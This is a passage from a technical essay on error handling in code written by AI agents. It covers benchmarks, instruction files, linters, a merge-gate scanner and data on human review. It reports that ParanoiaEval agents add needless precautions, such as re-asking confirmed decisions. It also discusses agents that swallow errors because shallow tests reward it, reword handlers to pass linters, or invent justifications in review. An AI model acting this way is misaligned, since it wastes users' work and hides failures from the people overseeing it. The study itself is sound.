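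Models may have started writing broad catches only recently, though the evidence is weak. Generic catches were not among the most common problems in the Java code that Improta and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 and similar models, while today's agents write many broad catches in Python. Developers have greatly expanded test-based reinforcement learning since then, which fits the reward explanation. But the languages, tasks and ways of counting also differ, so the change could have other causes.

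### The experiment that would decide

The clearest test would compare copies of one model saved after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) and after reinforcement learning. Each copy would write the same functions, all of which call something that can fail. Parris lists such a comparison, between a base model and the same model after training on human feedback, as future work. Nobody appears to have published one that counts handlers.

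The scoring has to cover the handlers themselves, so the usual coding benchmarks wouldn't be enough. Two people would label each call blind, as the previous section describes, and report separate rates per call for unneeded, missing and badly written handlers. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so every copy should get the same half-written file to continue.

If the pretrained copy already writes as many bad handlers as the final one, imitation of the pretraining code is enough to explain them. If the rate rises during reinforcement learning, the rewards are at least partly responsible. If it rises sharply during supervised fine-tuning, the example solutions are the likely source, and the developers should check who or what wrote them.

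A second comparison would test the arithmetic directly by running reinforcement learning twice from the same fine-tuned copy on the same tasks, once with shallow tests and once with strict ones. If the reward explanation is right, the model's code should swallow more errors after the shallow run, whereas imitation would lead to little difference between the two.

Researchers already run experiments with this structure for other purposes. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that one model solved 31.9% of 270 real software issues on its first attempt as a base model, 35.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 43.0% after reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained several versions from the same fine-tuned copy with different rewards, and one rewarded only for correct results solved 39.6%. Labelling the error handlers in the patches from such a study would take little work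 compared with the training.

A team outside the large companies could try a rough version of this comparison with any open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Many developers publish only the base model and the finished one. Comparing those two would show whether later training makes handlers worse, but it couldn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the example solutions.

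## Deciding what a handler should do and instructing the agent

A team that uses another company's model cannot retrain it, but it can work out what should happen when an operation fails and tell the agent. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Which errors can occur here, leaving out any that earlier code or a type check already rules out?
2. Who can act on each error: this function, a caller, the user, or only a programmer?
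3. Is it safe to repeat the operation?
4. Would a substitute value be true enough for the caller's purpose, and could the caller tell that it was a substitute?
5. What does this function have to clean up, and who needs to know about the error?

The default is to propagate errors to the caller. A function needs a handler only if it can fix the problem, has something to clean up or record, or can add information the caller lacks.

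### The price lookup

`get_price` can fail in at least three ways. It raises a `ConnectionError` when the database is unreachable and a `KeyError` when a programmer has misspelled the column name. When the product doesn't exist, many database libraries return `None`, and the next line crashes with a type error that doesn't mention products.

A dropped connection may recover after a short wait, and if it doesn't, the checkout page can show an apology. If the page receives a clear error for a discontinued product, it can remove the product from the basket. Only a programmer can fix a misspelled column name, so the `KeyError` should propagate to the code that logs crashes and alerts someone.

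The price lookup is safe to retry. The checkout needs the current price, so only the catalogue page can use yesterday's, and that fallback belongs in the catalogue's own code. The code that borrowed the database connection must return it.

```python
def get_price(db, product_id):
    row = db.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
    if row is None:
        raise ProductNotFound(product_id)
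    return row["price"]
```

This version has no handler. It needs the bounded retry from earlier only if the database library doesn't already retry. If the library tries each query three times and `get_price` also retries, calling the library up to three times, each lookup during an outage sends nine queries to a database that is already failing.

### A charge that must not happen twice

When a shop charges a card, the bank may decline it, which the customer can fix by using another one. The connection may also time out, which leaves the shop unsure whether the customer has paid, so it can't simply try again without risking a second charge. Any substitute result would be a guess, since "paid" might give the goods away and "failed" might lead the customer to pay again.

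Many payment services solve the retry problem with an idempotency key, a label that the shop sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the first result instead of charging again.

```python
def charge_order(db, payments, order):
    db.set_status(order.id, "payment pending")
    try:
        receipt = payments.charge(order.card, order.total, key=order.payment_id)
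    except CardDeclined:
        db.set_status(order.id, "declined")
        raise
    db.set_status(order.id, "paid")
    return receipt
```

The shop creates `payment_id` once, when the customer presses "Pay". If an agent writes code that generates a new `payment_id` inside the retry loop, the code looks almost the same but no longer protects against duplicate charges.

The code has no handler for the timeout because the order already has the right status. A scheduled job can find orders pending for more than a few minutes and check the payment service for the outcome of each one. This also covers a server that loses power halfway through, which no handler could catch. The only handler catches the one error whose outcome is certain, and it still passes the error on so that the page can request another card.

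### Do models know which errors can occur?

Choosing a handler starts with knowing what can go wrong. *THROWBENCH* (Prenner and Robbes, 2025) tests part of this knowledge by showing a model a short program with its input and asking which exception from a list the program will raise, if any. It uses 2,466 programs that people submitted to programming contests in Python, Java, C# and Ruby, most of which crash. One Java program, for example, divides by an input value of 0.

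Six open models scored between 19% and 38% on F1, a measure that combines how often a model's answers were right with how many of the real cases it found. The models were fairly small, and Prenner and Robbes ran compressed versions of most of them, which may have lowered the scores a little.

Newer models do much better, as long as the prompt mentions exceptions. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested three of them on 834 inputs that made small Python functions crash. The researchers first used a prompt that asked for the function's output without mentioning exceptions, then added an instruction to name any exception, with one example.

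| Model | Right exception, original prompt | Right exception, prompt mentions exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 72% | 88% |

The original prompt gave the models no obvious way to answer "it crashes", so they scored low partly because they followed the prompt literally. An agent asked to write a price lookup is in a similar position, because the request usually describes only what should happen when everything works.

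Spiess and colleagues also tested a longer prompt, which mentioned both exceptions and data types, on inputs that ran normally. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these inputs fell from 81% to 76%, and it wrongly predicted a crash in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. The other two models were unaffected.

Both tests use small, self-contained programs, where the error can be worked out from the code alone. But the code of `get_price` doesn't show that `db.query` raises a `ConnectionError`, so the model has to know the library or look it up.

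### Systems that look up the exceptions

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *From Misuse to Mastery*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) this knowledge from Java's official documentation. They extracted 19,057 exceptions, each with the condition that triggers it, for 11,477 library methods. The system, called KPC, then works in steps:

1. ChatGPT writes the code.
2. It lists the library methods that the code uses.
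3. For each exception in the documentation of those methods, the system asks ChatGPT whether the code handles it.
4. If any answer is no, the system sends back the exact condition and exception and asks for a rewrite.
5. The system repeats the check until nothing is unhandled.

About 90% of the 3,079 tasks finished within ten rounds. The slowest took 28, partly because a rewrite can introduce new unhandled exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed 384 randomly chosen programs and approved 56 of ChatGPT's original versions and 380 of KPC's. An automatic test generator found 31 bugs in the originals and 13 in the KPC versions.

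However, the reviewers' standard favoured KPC. One of the paper's examples swaps two elements of a list, and its approved solution adds a check that throws an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` if the index is out of range. According to the documentation that Ren and colleagues quote, the list's own methods already throw that exception for a bad index. Under the five questions, the check is unnecessary, and it was fine for the original code to let the error propagate.

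Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models overlook fragile code, catch the wrong exceptions and handle them badly. Their system, *Seeker*, divides the work among five AI agents (Scanner, Detector, Predator, Ranker and Handler), which find fragile code and choose and write its handlers using a prepared collection of knowledge about exceptions.

CatchAll, which Tao and colleagues published in January 2026, also takes the project's own code into account. It fills in a handler for a given piece of Java code in five steps:

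1. It builds a map from library methods to exceptions by collecting `try` blocks from about 3,200 Android projects and recording which exceptions programmers caught around which calls.
2. It traces the calls that the code makes through the project's files, since the error may start several functions away.
3. It looks up those calls in the map and asks a language model to choose the likeliest exception.
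4. It retrieves the 20 most similar handlers from other projects and asks the model to turn them into a general pattern.
5. It asks the model to adapt the pattern to the code.

Using GPT-4o, CatchAll chose the same exception as the human programmer in 53.6% of 1,000 cases, compared with 39.2% for GPT-4o alone. In a separate set of 100 cases with tests that trigger the error, CatchAll's handler passed in 29, compared with 15 for Seeker, 13 for GPT-4o alone and 9 for KPC. The best competitor, a general tool that completes code using its project context, passed in 25, and a gap of four cases could easily be due to chance. Without its map from methods to exceptions, CatchAll passed in only 9 cases, so that map seems to matter most.

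Tao and colleagues say KPC scored low because it always rethrows the exception, whereas these tests required the program to recover. Each system therefore looks best when judged by its own definition of good handling.

CatchAll is also given locations where a human had already written a handler, so it never has to decide whether one is needed. Tao and colleagues recommend catching errors as early as appropriate and don't generate code that propagates them. Their map also reflects how Android programmers write handlers, so a broad catch in the source projects links `Exception` to every call inside it. The sample pattern in CatchAll's prompt logs the error and then assigns a default value, which is a silent fallback if the caller can't tell that an error occurred.

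### Specifying the error with a test

Developers can also specify the behaviour they want in a test before the code exists. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, took 304 Java methods that throw exceptions, deleted the lines that detect the problem and throw, and asked models to restore them from the tests. In one project, a fax service loses its state if a program initialises it twice, so the test does this and expects a `FaxException`.

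The tool ExCoder adds information to the prompt. It runs the tests and marks which lines they reach and which exceptions already occur. It also lists the variables and methods the code could use, shows how to construct the required exception, and includes tests of normal behaviour so that the model doesn't break it. With GPT-5 Mini, the first attempt passed the developers' tests 95% of the time, compared with about 83% when the model saw only the method and the tests for exceptions. For the open model Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the figures were 86% and 73%.

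These results are far better than CatchAll's, although the models and tasks differ. One likely reason is that the test already specifies what the program should do, which is the hardest part to decide. ExCoder doesn't help decide that, and it only covers code that raises errors, so a developer would still have to decide which code should catch the `FaxException`.

### Precautions that a known fact rules out

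The 11.2% to 58.7% range given earlier for needless defensive steps comes from *ParanoiaEval*. The benchmark has 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source Python and Go projects. The tasks in each pair are the same except that one includes a fact that makes some precaution unnecessary. Eight models attempted every task three times, for 9,600 runs. Claude Opus 5 took an unnecessary precaution most often, in 58.7% of the runs where the fact was present, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 least often, in 11.2%. OpenAI's four models ranged from 18.2% to 25.5%.

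In one pair, both versions of the task give the agent the same instruction, which is to replace an old way of counting bits with Python's newer `int.bit_count()`, and the same two lines need changing. The project supports only Python 3.10 and later, where the method always exists, so in the first version a fallback for older versions is pointless. In the second, a note in the code explains that another tool copies these files and still runs on Python 3.8, so a fallback is reasonable.

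The overall figures aren't a rate of unneeded handlers, because they also count extra test runs, backup files and requests to confirm a decision the user has already made. *ParanoiaEval* gives no separate figure for guards in code, but it does divide the precautions by the kind of fact that rules them out:

| What the fact establishes | Took the precaution, fact absent | Took the precaution, fact present |
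|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Something or someone else deals with it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| How much checking is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The top row is the closest to error handling. In 28 of its 50 tasks, the typical unneeded precaution is a guard, a fallback, a broad catch or a repeated check of something the code already guarantees. In the other 22, it is something like a backup, lock or checkpoint. Individual models ranged from 12.7% to 48.7% on this row.

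Knowing that a failure was impossible lowered the rate by nine percentage points, while a limit the user stated lowered it by 52. The facts in the top two rows were mostly in the project's files, and those in the bottom two were in the user's instruction. The researchers caution that where the facts were may explain part of the difference. If it does, a team can help by putting such facts in the instruction.

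Tests catch little of this, since 92.7% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution still completed the task. Twenty experienced developers rated 800 successful runs without knowing which ones the benchmark had flagged. In the top row's category, they would have accepted 45% of the flagged runs without changes, compared with 78% of the others.

*ParanoiaEval* measures only excessive precautions, so an agent that never handled any error would do very well on it, apart from failing some tasks. The researchers also removed the projects' instruction files for coding agents, so the results describe agents working without that guidance.

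### Instruction files

Many programmers now keep such guidance in a file, often called `AGENTS.md`, that the agent reads before it starts. According to Vaughan (2026), OpenAI's Codex loads this file automatically and keeps it when condensing a long conversation, whereas instructions typed into the prompt can get lost. A file in a subdirectory can override the general rules, so the payment code can have its own.

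The rules are much the same everywhere: fail early, pass errors to the caller, don't invent default values, and don't guard against missing data that should always exist. Vaughan's sample file has a one-line version, "Errors propagate; no silent catches". OpenAI's recommended text for GPT-5.3-Codex warns against broad catches and against returning early on invalid input without logging or some other notification. That last rule still allows a function to log the problem and return nothing, so the caller doesn't find out what went wrong.

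I know of no published experiment that gives a current coding agent these rules and counts the handlers with and without them. The closest is an older test by Ren and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT for 92 Java programs with four levels of instruction and labelled the results by hand:

| Result | No instruction | "Please pay attention to potential exceptions" | Names the exception | Gives the exact condition |
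|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing handling | 81 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong handling | 4 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse of `try`/`catch` | 5 | 20 | 41 | 0 |
| Good | 2 | 14 | 47 | 89 |

The general reminder mostly replaced missing handlers with bad ones. Naming the exception doubled the misuse of `try`/`catch` again, because the prompt told ChatGPT what to catch but not when it would occur. Each program got only one label, and missing handling took priority, so some of the bad handlers may have been there from the start. The "missing" count probably also includes programs that were right to let the error propagate. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but as in Spiess's and *ParanoiaEval*'s results, specific information helped more than a general call for caution.

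An instruction file should therefore contain facts as well as rules. For the shop, it might look like this:

```
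## Error handling
- Let errors propagate unless this function can fix them
  or has something to clean up or record.
- Catch named exceptions only.
- Return a substitute value only if the caller can tell
  it is a substitute.
```

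## Facts
- load_config() checks every key at startup. Don't check again.
- The database client retries dropped connections three times.
- payments.charge() may time out after the money has moved.
  Always pass order.payment_id as the key.
```

The facts in the file need to be kept up to date. If somebody replaces the database client with one that doesn't retry and doesn't update the file, it will mislead the agent in later changes, much as the outdated manual misled people in Tokyo.

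Current agents act on specific instructions. In *ParanoiaEval*, the share of runs with extra checking fell from 78.5% to 26.4% when the user's instruction stated how much was enough. However, those limits covered things like the scope of testing and the length of a report, and did not cover handlers.

### A second pass

Some programmers also have the agent review its own changes and rewrite any code that returns a placeholder after an error. They find that an agent may break a rule while writing code but still recognise the violation afterwards. This is plausible because the agent has to attend to many things while writing and only one during the review.

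KPC is a second pass of this kind, and its results suggest asking narrow questions. When Ren and colleagues asked ChatGPT simply whether code handled all exceptions in good practice, it approved 34% of the original programs and 71% of KPC's. The human reviewers approved 15% and 99%. So the general question was too lenient with the code the reviewers disliked and too harsh with the code they liked. A more useful request makes the agent account for each handler:

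```
List every handler, default value and early return in this diff.
For each one, name the error it deals with and the call that
can raise it. If you can't name one, remove the handler.
If the caller can't tell the returned value from a real result,
raise an error instead. Keep retries, clean-up and fallbacks
that have a reason, and state the reason. Then list the calls
that can fail and leave something half done if they do.
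```

For the `get_price` that returns 0, the agent should notice that 0 may be a real price and replace the fallback with an error. The last sentence is there to catch missing handlers, which a search for silent fallbacks would not find. It makes sense to run this pass in a new session, so the agent doesn't start from its earlier reasons for writing the code, and to stop after two or three rounds, because rewriting can create new problems.

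An agent can skip part of a review or invent a reason for a bad handler. Teams can enforce the simplest rules, such as the ban on bare `except:`, with a linter.

### How a blanket ban removes needed handlers

"Don't write defensive code" is shorter than any of this, and it fails on ordinary cases. One of the tasks in *ParanoiaEval* comes from Dynaconf, a Python library for loading settings. A user can give it either a module name or a file name, so it tries one and falls back to the other. In simplified form:

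```python
try:
    return importlib.import_module(filename)
except (ImportError, TypeError):
    return load_by_file_name(filename)
```

This handler had a real bug. If the settings module existed but contained a faulty import of its own, Dynaconf treated it as missing and hid the error. An agent with a strict rule against fallbacks might delete the whole handler, and then every user who gives a file name would get a crash. The correct fix changes one word, `ImportError` to `ModuleNotFoundError`, and the task's tests check both that a missing module still triggers the fallback and that other import errors get through. (Even the fixed handler catches slightly too much, because Python also raises `ModuleNotFoundError` when the settings module imports a package that nobody has installed.)

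The same rule could lead to the removal of the bounded retry, the `finally` block that returns a database connection, and the handler that marks an order as declined. All three look defensive, and a test suite that uses only a working database and a valid card would pass without them.

A team testing a new instruction therefore needs to measure the rates of unneeded and missing handlers separately, as described earlier. Suppose an agent does the same 40 tasks with and without a ban on defensive code. The tasks contain 160 calls whose errors should propagate and 40 whose errors need handling on the spot.

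| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded handlers, out of 160 | 48 (30%) | 16 (10%) |
| Missing handlers, out of 40 | 6 (15%) | 18 (45%) |
| All mistakes | 54 | 34 |

In this invented example, the ban cuts the total number of mistakes by more than a third, but the agent now leaves out nearly half of the handlers that the code needs. One of the twelve newly missing handlers could leak a database connection on every failed lookup, while an unneeded handler that raises the error again takes a reader a few seconds. Before adopting the rule, the team should weigh the two counts by the harm each kind of mistake would do in its own system, and look at the missing handlers one by one.

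## Checking handlers before code is merged: static analysis and review

Agents sometimes don't follow their instructions, so a team also needs to check agent-written handlers before merging them. Static analysis can check every change in seconds, but it only recognises patterns in the code. A human reviewer can judge whether a fallback makes sense but has limited time.

### How Aspirator works

Aspirator is the checker that Yuan and colleagues built from the three simplest kinds of mistake behind their catastrophic failures. It reads Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, one instruction at a time. For each instruction that can throw an exception, it finds the `catch` block that would receive it. It warns if that block does any of the following:

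- It is empty or contains only a log statement.
- It has "TODO" or "FIXME" in its comments.
- It catches a general type, such as `Throwable`, that could cover several different exceptions, and then shuts the program down.

A text search could find `catch (Throwable t)` but could not show which exceptions it might catch. Aspirator lists them in its warning, along with the instructions that throw them, so a developer can quickly judge how serious the problem is.

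Some empty handlers are harmless because the next lines deal with the error:

```java
Config config = null;
try {
    config = load(path);
} catch (IOException e) { }
if (config == null) {
    config = defaultConfig();
}
```

Aspirator gives no warning here because the `try` block sets a variable that the code checks straight after the `catch`. It also gives no warning if the `try` block ends by leaving the function or loop, since all the code after an empty `catch` is then effectively the handler.

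Developers can also tell Aspirator to ignore particular exceptions and methods. The researchers excluded "file not found" exceptions, which rarely indicated a real problem, as well as the closing and shutdown methods mentioned earlier.

### What Aspirator found

Fixing the mistakes that Aspirator detects would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems Yuan's team studied, or about 13 of 40. But the team derived the rules from those same failures, so this figure is biased upward.

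A fairer test was to run the checker on the latest stable versions of nine systems, including Hive, Spark and the Tomcat web server. Each scan took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. Across 36,745 handlers, Aspirator gave 615 warnings, or about one for every 60 handlers. The researchers sorted them by hand:

| Verdict | Warnings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | 121 | The handler could definitely lead to a failure |
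| Bad practice | 379 | The researchers could not tell what would follow |
| False positive | 115 | The handler clearly would not cause a failure |

Of the 121 bugs Aspirator found, 101 were ignored errors, 16 were unfinished handlers and 4 were broad catches that could shut down a cluster. One ignored error was in the HDFS code that recovers users' data by replaying a log of recent edits. If the replay failed, HDFS carried on without the data. Most of the nine systems already ran FindBugs, a Java checker with over 400 rules, on every change, but Aspirator still found new bugs in all of them.

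The team reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices. Developers fixed 73, confirmed another 70, rejected 17 and did not reply to the rest. All the rejected reports concerned bad practices, and the team reclassified them as false positives.

That makes false positives 19% of the warnings, but the real share is probably higher. Developers rejected 17 of the 75 bad practices they responded to. If they had rejected the same share of the 309 that nobody reported, about 30% of all warnings would be false. That is still a manageable rate for a tool that flags so few handlers. Most of the false positives occurred because Aspirator doesn't follow calls into other functions. If the example above had checked `if (!isLoaded())` instead of `config == null`, Aspirator would have warned.

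The developers' replies were mixed. One wrote that "ignoring exceptions is bad precisely for this reason", after seeing an ignored error in a feature nobody would have examined. Another wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

### What current linters catch

Pylint and Ruff, two linters for Python, both have a rule against `except Exception`. The documentation for Pylint's rule, *broad-exception-caught / W0718*, includes an example program that imports an optional module and sets it to `None` if anything goes wrong. The corrected version catches only `ImportError`. According to the documentation, a broad catch could hide a missing system library, but Python often raises `ImportError` for that too, so the corrected version could also hide it.

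Ruff's rule, described in *blind-except (BLE001)*, is more lenient. It ignores handlers that raise the exception again or log it with a stack trace. A later change, *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)*, extended the logging exemption to every level, including `debug`, which many production systems don't record. Aspirator, by contrast, warns about handlers that only log. A handler of this kind caused HBase to lose table regions, as described earlier.

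The Python security guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) allows programs to suppress exceptions while releasing resources such as files and network sockets, as long as this doesn't affect what the program does later. The linter rules it lists for finding violations all target the bare `except:`, so they would miss `except Exception: pass`.

For JavaScript, ESLint's *no-empty* rule warns about empty blocks, including empty `catch` blocks. Any comment inside the block turns the warning off, even one like HBase's "Will never happen". ESLint's *preserve-caught-error* rule warns when a handler throws a new error without attaching the original as its cause. ESLint (2026) extended this rule in July so that teams can add their own error types, such as `PaymentError`.

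In Go, errcheck finds calls whose returned error the program never stores. By default it accepts this line, because the programmer has explicitly discarded the error by assigning it to an underscore:

```go
price, _ := queryPrice(db, id)
```

Go functions usually return a zero value along with an error, so the price here is 0 when the database is down. This is a silent fallback without any handler. Errcheck reports such lines only with its optional `-blank` flag. It doesn't examine errors that a program stores in variables, so it misses an error that a later call overwrites before anyone checks it. Rubio González and colleagues searched Linux for this mistake, and errcheck's documentation recommends another tool, staticcheck, for finding it.

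Rust's compiler warns when a program ignores a `Result`, and Clippy, the standard Rust linter, has an optional rule against `unwrap`. But `unwrap` stops the program when there is an error. An agent that has to remove it might write `query_price(db, id).unwrap_or(0)`, which satisfies the rule but sets the price to zero when the query fails.

### One silent fallback in three versions

The `get_price` function that returns 0 when the database is down can take several forms. The first is the one shown earlier:

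```python
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The second logs the error with a traceback:

```python
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("price lookup failed")
        return 0
```

The third names its exceptions:

```python
    except (ConnectionError, KeyError):
        return 0
```

All three charge the customer nothing during an outage. This is what the rules would do with them, if Aspirator's rules applied to Python:

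| Handler | Pylint | Ruff | Aspirator's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad catch, returns 0 | Warns | Warns | No warning |
| Broad catch, logs, returns 0 | Warns | No warning | No warning |
| Named exceptions, returns 0 | No warning | No warning | No warning |

Aspirator's rules miss all three because a handler that returns a value is neither empty nor log-only. The second version is better because an engineer can find the error in the log, and the third lets unexpected errors through. But the caller still gets 0 with no sign that the price is made up. No rule about the handler's form can determine whether returning 0 is a bug, because that depends on what 0 means to the checkout page. `return 0` would be correct in a function that counts unread messages for a small badge, if the shop doesn't mind the badge being wrong for a minute.

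An agent that has to clear all linter warnings can turn the first version into the second or third with a single edit. A falling warning count therefore doesn't prove that the handlers are improving, so people still need to read a sample of them.

A team can, however, easily list the handlers that someone should read. This function fits into the counting script from earlier and picks out every handler that never raises an error:

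```python
def needs_reader(handler):
    return not any(isinstance(n, ast.Raise)
                   for n in ast.walk(handler))
```

The check flags all three versions of the fallback. It also flags correct handlers, such as the one that ignores a missing cache file, so it should produce a list of handlers to review and not block changes. It misses handlers that raise an error in some cases and return a false value in others.

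### AIRA's 15 checks as a merge gate

AIRA, the scanner that Parris used to compare AI and human code, covers more than the linters do. A team could use it as a merge gate, an automatic check that a change has to pass before anyone can merge it. These are its 15 checks, with the severity Parris's scan of six company systems gave to their findings:

| What the check looks for | Severity |
|---|---|
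| Success reported after a critical operation failed | High |
| Audit records lost without stopping the program | High |
| Swallowed exceptions | Mixed |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | Low |
| Flags or overrides that turn off safeguards | High |
| `None` that could mean either "nothing there" or "it failed" | Medium |
| Separate copies of the same logic that have drifted apart | People only |
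| Background tasks that nothing supervises | Medium |
| Safety rules relaxed in test environments | High |
| Startup that continues after a failure | High |
| Random settings in code that makes decisions | High |
| Results that nobody can trace to their source | People only |
| Degraded results presented as reliable | Medium |
| Many tests of success but few of failure | Mixed |
| Repeated writes with no protection against duplicates | High |

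Parris's example for the first check is a function that saves data and, if the save fails, logs a warning but still returns a status of "ok". A linter might flag the broad catch, but AIRA flags the false "ok", which is the real problem. The last check would cover a loop that retries a card charge without an idempotency key.

A reviewer marks each check PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and a FAIL must include the file, the line and a description. Parris recommends treating UNKNOWN as a failure in critical code until somebody has checked by hand. The scanner always returns UNKNOWN for the two checks that only people can do, so applying this rule everywhere would delay every merge. The rule is better reserved for areas like payments and audit records.

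Blocking merges only on high-severity findings would be a poor compromise, at least for silent fallbacks, because AIRA rates all its fallback findings as low severity. Blocking merges on every finding would be worse, because AIRA produced about 1.25 findings per AI-written file and 0.96 per human-written file in the matched comparison. At that rate, a typical change to five AI-written files would produce about six findings.

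Nobody knows how many of those six would be real defects, because Parris counted what the scanner flagged but did not verify the findings. Yuan's team, by contrast, read every warning and asked developers about many of them. A team could start by running AIRA without blocking merges and labelling 50 findings from each check as real or false. If 40 of the 50 are real, the check's true rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which may be good enough to block merges on that check. Reviewers can still read the findings from checks that do worse. The merge check should also count only findings that the change introduces, or the first person to edit an old file will have to fix all its existing findings.

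### A language model against the scanner

The language model that Parris tried as a reviewer, mentioned earlier, was MiniMax-M2. In this small exploratory test, it answered the same checks on code from one of the company systems, including three files short enough to fit in full:

| File | Checks the scanner failed | Of those, the model also failed |
|---|---|---|
| `critic_infrastructure.py` | 7 | 5 |
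| `deliberation.py` | 7 | 0 |
| `startup.py` | 8 | 0 |

The model marked as passed 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed, including those for swallowed exceptions and lost audit records. Nobody verified which verdicts were right, so the scanner may have been too strict. The test also covers only one model and three files, from a system whose problems had inspired the checks.

Parris's headline figure, that the scanner reported 44 times as many problems as the model, is even less informative. The scanner counts every place where a pattern occurs, while the model answered check by check, so in the first file the scanner reported 34 findings and the model 6, although they disagreed on only 2 of the 7 failed checks. Some of the larger scans also cut off the code to fit the model's prompt. In the scan of the whole repository of 1,124 files, the model reported nothing.

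### How often people review agents' changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% had some human participation.

*Who Finishes the Job?* cites the 61.4% as the share without human review, but the share without any recorded human participation is 84%. However, Duma's team could see only comments, so code that a maintainer read carefully and approved without commenting counts as unreviewed.

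The low rate seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. In the remaining repositories, people took part in about 10% of agents' pull requests.

However, people comment differently on agents' changes. In the shared repositories, about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. About two thirds of their comments on agents' pull requests counted as human review, but that category includes brief remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Most of the rest were commands to other automated tools, such as test runners.

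These pull requests date from 2025, when agents wrote far less code than they do now. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has newer data from a mid-sized software company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half.

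| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

Humans continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment. If the AI reviewer missed a bad handler, a person with little time to look for it would increasingly have had to catch it.

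*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported lower initial trust in AI pull requests than in human ones. But the checks they reported doing were largely the same for both. That would be a problem if AI code tends to go wrong in places reviewers don't normally check, such as error paths.

Some evidence suggests that AI code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong, Noei and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, where people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

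### Who fixes agents' code afterwards

*Who Finishes the Job?* measured how often merged changes needed fixing. The researchers looked for later pull requests in the same repository that were marked as fixes, arrived within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Two people and then a language model judged whether each one repaired the original change. A person rechecked 60 of the model's positive judgments and found that 54 were right.

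Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5% had a verified fix within 30 days. Over a period shared by both groups, 3.7% of agents' changes needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

When an agent's change needed a fix, the same agent opened the fix 69.6% of the time, a person 27.4%, and another agent the rest. People opened 89% of the fixes to human changes. These figures don't show who noticed the problem, since a developer may have found the bug and asked the agent to fix it.

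Among pull requests in the same repository with the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a verified fix. Commit counts could help a reviewer with limited time decide which changes to read most carefully.

### Why flat reverts don't rule out silent errors

The company that He and colleagues studied offers some reassuring evidence. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and ten months later output per developer had about doubled. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, though it should have risen if the new code had been much worse. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in that repository than a new feature.

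This is good evidence that code quality did not suddenly collapse, even though people were reviewing less of the code. It is much weaker evidence about swallowed errors. People revert a change only after they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of writing a fix. A swallowed error usually goes unnoticed, so nobody looks for the change responsible.

An error-handling bug may also surface too late for developers to revert the code. If a shop's database goes down about once every six months, the `get_price` that returns 0 has roughly a one in 13 chance of running during an outage in its first two weeks. If the outage comes later, other changes will probably depend on that code, and developers will write a fix instead of reverting it. Most of the AI-labelled code in the study was also fairly new, because the share of such pull requests rose fastest after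 November 2025 and the data ended in April 2026.

He and colleagues note that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts. They estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

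A team that wants to know whether its AI code hides errors should therefore also track problems that surface later. When it investigates an incident, it can record whether a handler hid the original error and when that handler was merged.

### How well reviewers find bad handlers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants faulty handlers in pull requests and counts how many of them reviewers find. Records of rejected pull requests don't help much. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 545 from agents and 109 from people, for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*. They found no clear reason for 67.9% of the rejections. Bugs or broken compatibility were the main stated reason for only about 1% in both groups. A count of rejections would also miss most successful reviews, because an author will usually correct a bad handler that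 a reviewer spots, and the change will still be merged.

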